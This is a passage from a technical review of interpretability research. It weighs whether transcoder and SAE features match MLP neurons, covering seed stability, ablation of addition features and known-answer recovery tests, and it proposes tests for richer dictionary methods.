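A feature that reflects something in the MLP should appear whatever random weights training starts from. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders, differing only in random seed, to imitate the layer 22 MLP of Gemma 3 4B with 64 active features per token. They count a feature as shared if the other run contains one with cosine similarity above 0.7 in both its read and its write direction.

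| Features in the dictionary | Shared between seeds | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 32 times as wide only doubles the number of features shared between seeds. At a million features, about 22,000 (2%) are shared, and they account for about 14% of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that 22,000 is close to the 20,480 combinations of neuron and sign in the layer. The match is suggestive, but fewer than half of the shared features at that width are neuron features. About 91% of neuron features reappear with the second seed, compared with about 1% of other features.

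Many of the other features keep part of their random starting direction through training. In a transcoder of this type with 262,000 features, the median cosine similarity between a feature's trained read direction and its random starting direction was 0.48 for non-neuron features and close to zero for neuron features. Two random directions in this space would have a similarity of about 0.02. There is therefore little reason to expect two runs with different starting points to learn the same non-neuron features.

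The results above are for TopK transcoders, and JumpReLU training changes them considerably. At the same width, a JumpReLU transcoder had about 67,000 features that recurred across seeds but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 80% of its stable features were not copies of neurons. This is the strongest evidence in the paper against the view that a transcoder consists of the model's neurons plus noise. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these stable non-neuron features are.

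*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also finds JumpReLU more stable than TopK, in this case for SAEs. SAEs trained on GPT-2 had a large subset of stable features, but the stable share collapsed for SAEs trained on a control GPT-2 with random weights. The paper argues that researchers need stability tests alongside automatic interpretation, because features that don't recur can still receive plausible explanations. The same caution applies to MOLT transforms, since the main evidence for them so far is that people find their conditions readable.

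### Removing the addition features

Shabalin and Piotrowski used the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, all in layer 18, to test whether matched features matter to the model. They took a public transcoder for this layer with about 131,000 features and selected the 87 whose write directions lie substantially within the 16-dimensional subspace that those neurons write to. Of these, 63 closely match one of the neurons in write direction, and the other 24 match less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski then subtracted the contributions of different groups from the MLP's output.

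| What they removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 well-matched features | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |

The paper's main text attributes the fall to 30.6% to neuron features, but its appendix shows that the fall is this large only when all 87 features are removed. Removing only the well-matched features causes a drop of 19 points. Removing only the other 24 causes no drop, but removing them along with the well-matched ones causes a further drop of 45 points.

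Shabalin and Piotrowski think the 24 are artifacts of incomplete training, and only ten of them fire on addition prompts. They may be right, for instance if training split one neuron's function between a good copy and several poor ones. But the poor copies would then perform part of the computation, and they can largely compensate for the good ones when those are missing. A researcher who kept only the neuron features would overlook the poor copies.

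### What the neurons miss

In the word-pair test, transcoder features matched most phrases and neurons matched almost none, which is the best evidence that transcoders find something neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski made the task hard by using pairs such as "social security" and including negative examples that contained only one of the two words.

Neurons also carry the information about a phrase, but they spread it over several units, while the transcoder gathers it into one. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, a classifier that uses eight neurons scores 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, almost the same as one that uses eight transcoder features. A classifier that uses a single unit scores 0.85 to 0.89 with a neuron and 0.96 to 0.99 with a transcoder feature.

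How often a transcoder matches the phrase depends on how it was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained at several dictionary sizes at once matched the phrase in 21.7% of cases. An ordinary TopK transcoder matched it in 2.6%, although its classification scores were similar. If the model itself had a distinct unit for each phrase, the training method probably wouldn't matter so much. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain to what extent the original model represents these features.

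The example with the word "red" is more convincing because it connects the transcoder's features to specific neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond. One fires on "red" and "transparent", another on colours in general, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder has features whose strongest examples are all the word "red". The write direction of one of these features has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' write directions, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. The transcoder seems to have combined ambiguous neurons into a clear feature, though this is one prompt.

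Across 113 classification tasks on broader concepts, the best single neuron scored higher on average than the best single transcoder feature in all eight models, by between 0.01 and 0.07. A separate test gave a language model ten excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit a further excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range, so it is easy to tell what a neuron responds to only near its maximum activation.

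### A model whose true units are known

Comparing features with neurons assumes that the neurons are the right units to find, which is uncertain for an ordinary MLP. *Sparse Transformer* removes this uncertainty by building a language model with interpretable units. The model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each token contribute to the output.

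These neurons are much easier to understand than ordinary ones. They scored 0.866 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.605 for neurons in a dense model with the same prediction loss and 0.5 for guessing. Small groups of them also explain single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", eleven neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability of "eat".

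In the recovery test, the transcoder and SAE each had 8,192 features with eight active, the same as the true layer, so in principle both could have reproduced its write directions perfectly. The average similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. In 256 dimensions, the closest of 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24, so both methods did better than chance, but neither came near a full recovery.

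The test is also easier than the real problem because the transcoder imitated the sparse layer itself, whereas an ordinary MLP presumably packs many features into each neuron. The paper studies this packing separately by training a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixes about 150 of the original neurons, but the paper doesn't report whether a transcoder trained on the dense copy would recover the original neurons.

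Shabalin and Piotrowski's imitation experiments show that the units of such a copy can be misleading. One neuron in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B fires on opening brackets in parenthetical remarks. In a smaller dense copy of the layer, the neuron that responds to opening brackets, in this case before citations, pushes the output in the wrong direction. Several other neurons, including one for dashes, produce the right effect, so the copy as a whole behaves roughly as it should even though reading its bracket neuron would give the wrong mechanism.

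### Tests still missing for richer units

No seed comparison or known-answer test of MOLT transforms, MxD experts or bilinear replacement layers seems to have been published. There are reasons to expect the first two to vary between seeds. If two MOLT transforms are nearly always active together, only the sum of their contributions affects the output, and training can divide it between them in many ways. Digit addition can be written exactly with either ten rotations or four graded transforms, so two seeds could learn different layers that are both correct. In an MxD, doubling one coordinate of every scaling vector and halving the matching row of the shared decoder leaves the output unchanged, so a comparison of scaling vectors across runs would have to correct for this.

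The closest evidence on quadratic units comes from autoencoders, which don't imitate an MLP. Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by 15% to 50%, while the subspaces they spanned agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity levels. Dooms and Gauderis argue that overall agreement matters more than agreement between individual latents, because latents without thresholds can rotate and combine while keeping the bilinear form.

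That argument is stronger for a bilinear replacement layer. Its hidden units may differ between runs, but two layers that compute the same function have the same interaction matrix for each output direction, and so the same eigenvectors wherever the eigenvalues are distinct. Layers that fit the MLP imperfectly could still differ, particularly for combinations of inputs that rarely occur in the training data.

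The Sparse Transformer can't be used to test whether a method recovers known transforms, because each of its true units has one linear encoder and one threshold, just like a transcoder's units. A fairer test would use a small language model trained with a MOLT in place of each MLP layer. Schug's sgatlin models already do something similar with rank-1 matrices. Researchers could train a dense gated MLP to imitate one of the MOLT layers, fit a new MOLT, an MxD and a transcoder to the dense copy, and check which of the three recovers the original gates and matrices.

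Arora and colleagues ask that every new dictionary method include a comparison with neurons, and neither the MOLT nor the MxD experiments include one. The cutoff of 0.7 wouldn't work for this comparison. A transform that bundled 32 neurons perfectly, with equal weights and perpendicular directions, would have a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{32}\approx 0.18$ with each neuron's rank-1 matrix. But two unrelated rank-1 matrices in Gemma 3 4B would typically have a similarity of about 0.0004, so the match would still be easy to detect. It would be better to measure how much of a transform's matrix a small group of neurons can reproduce, and whether those neurons' gates open when the transform's does.
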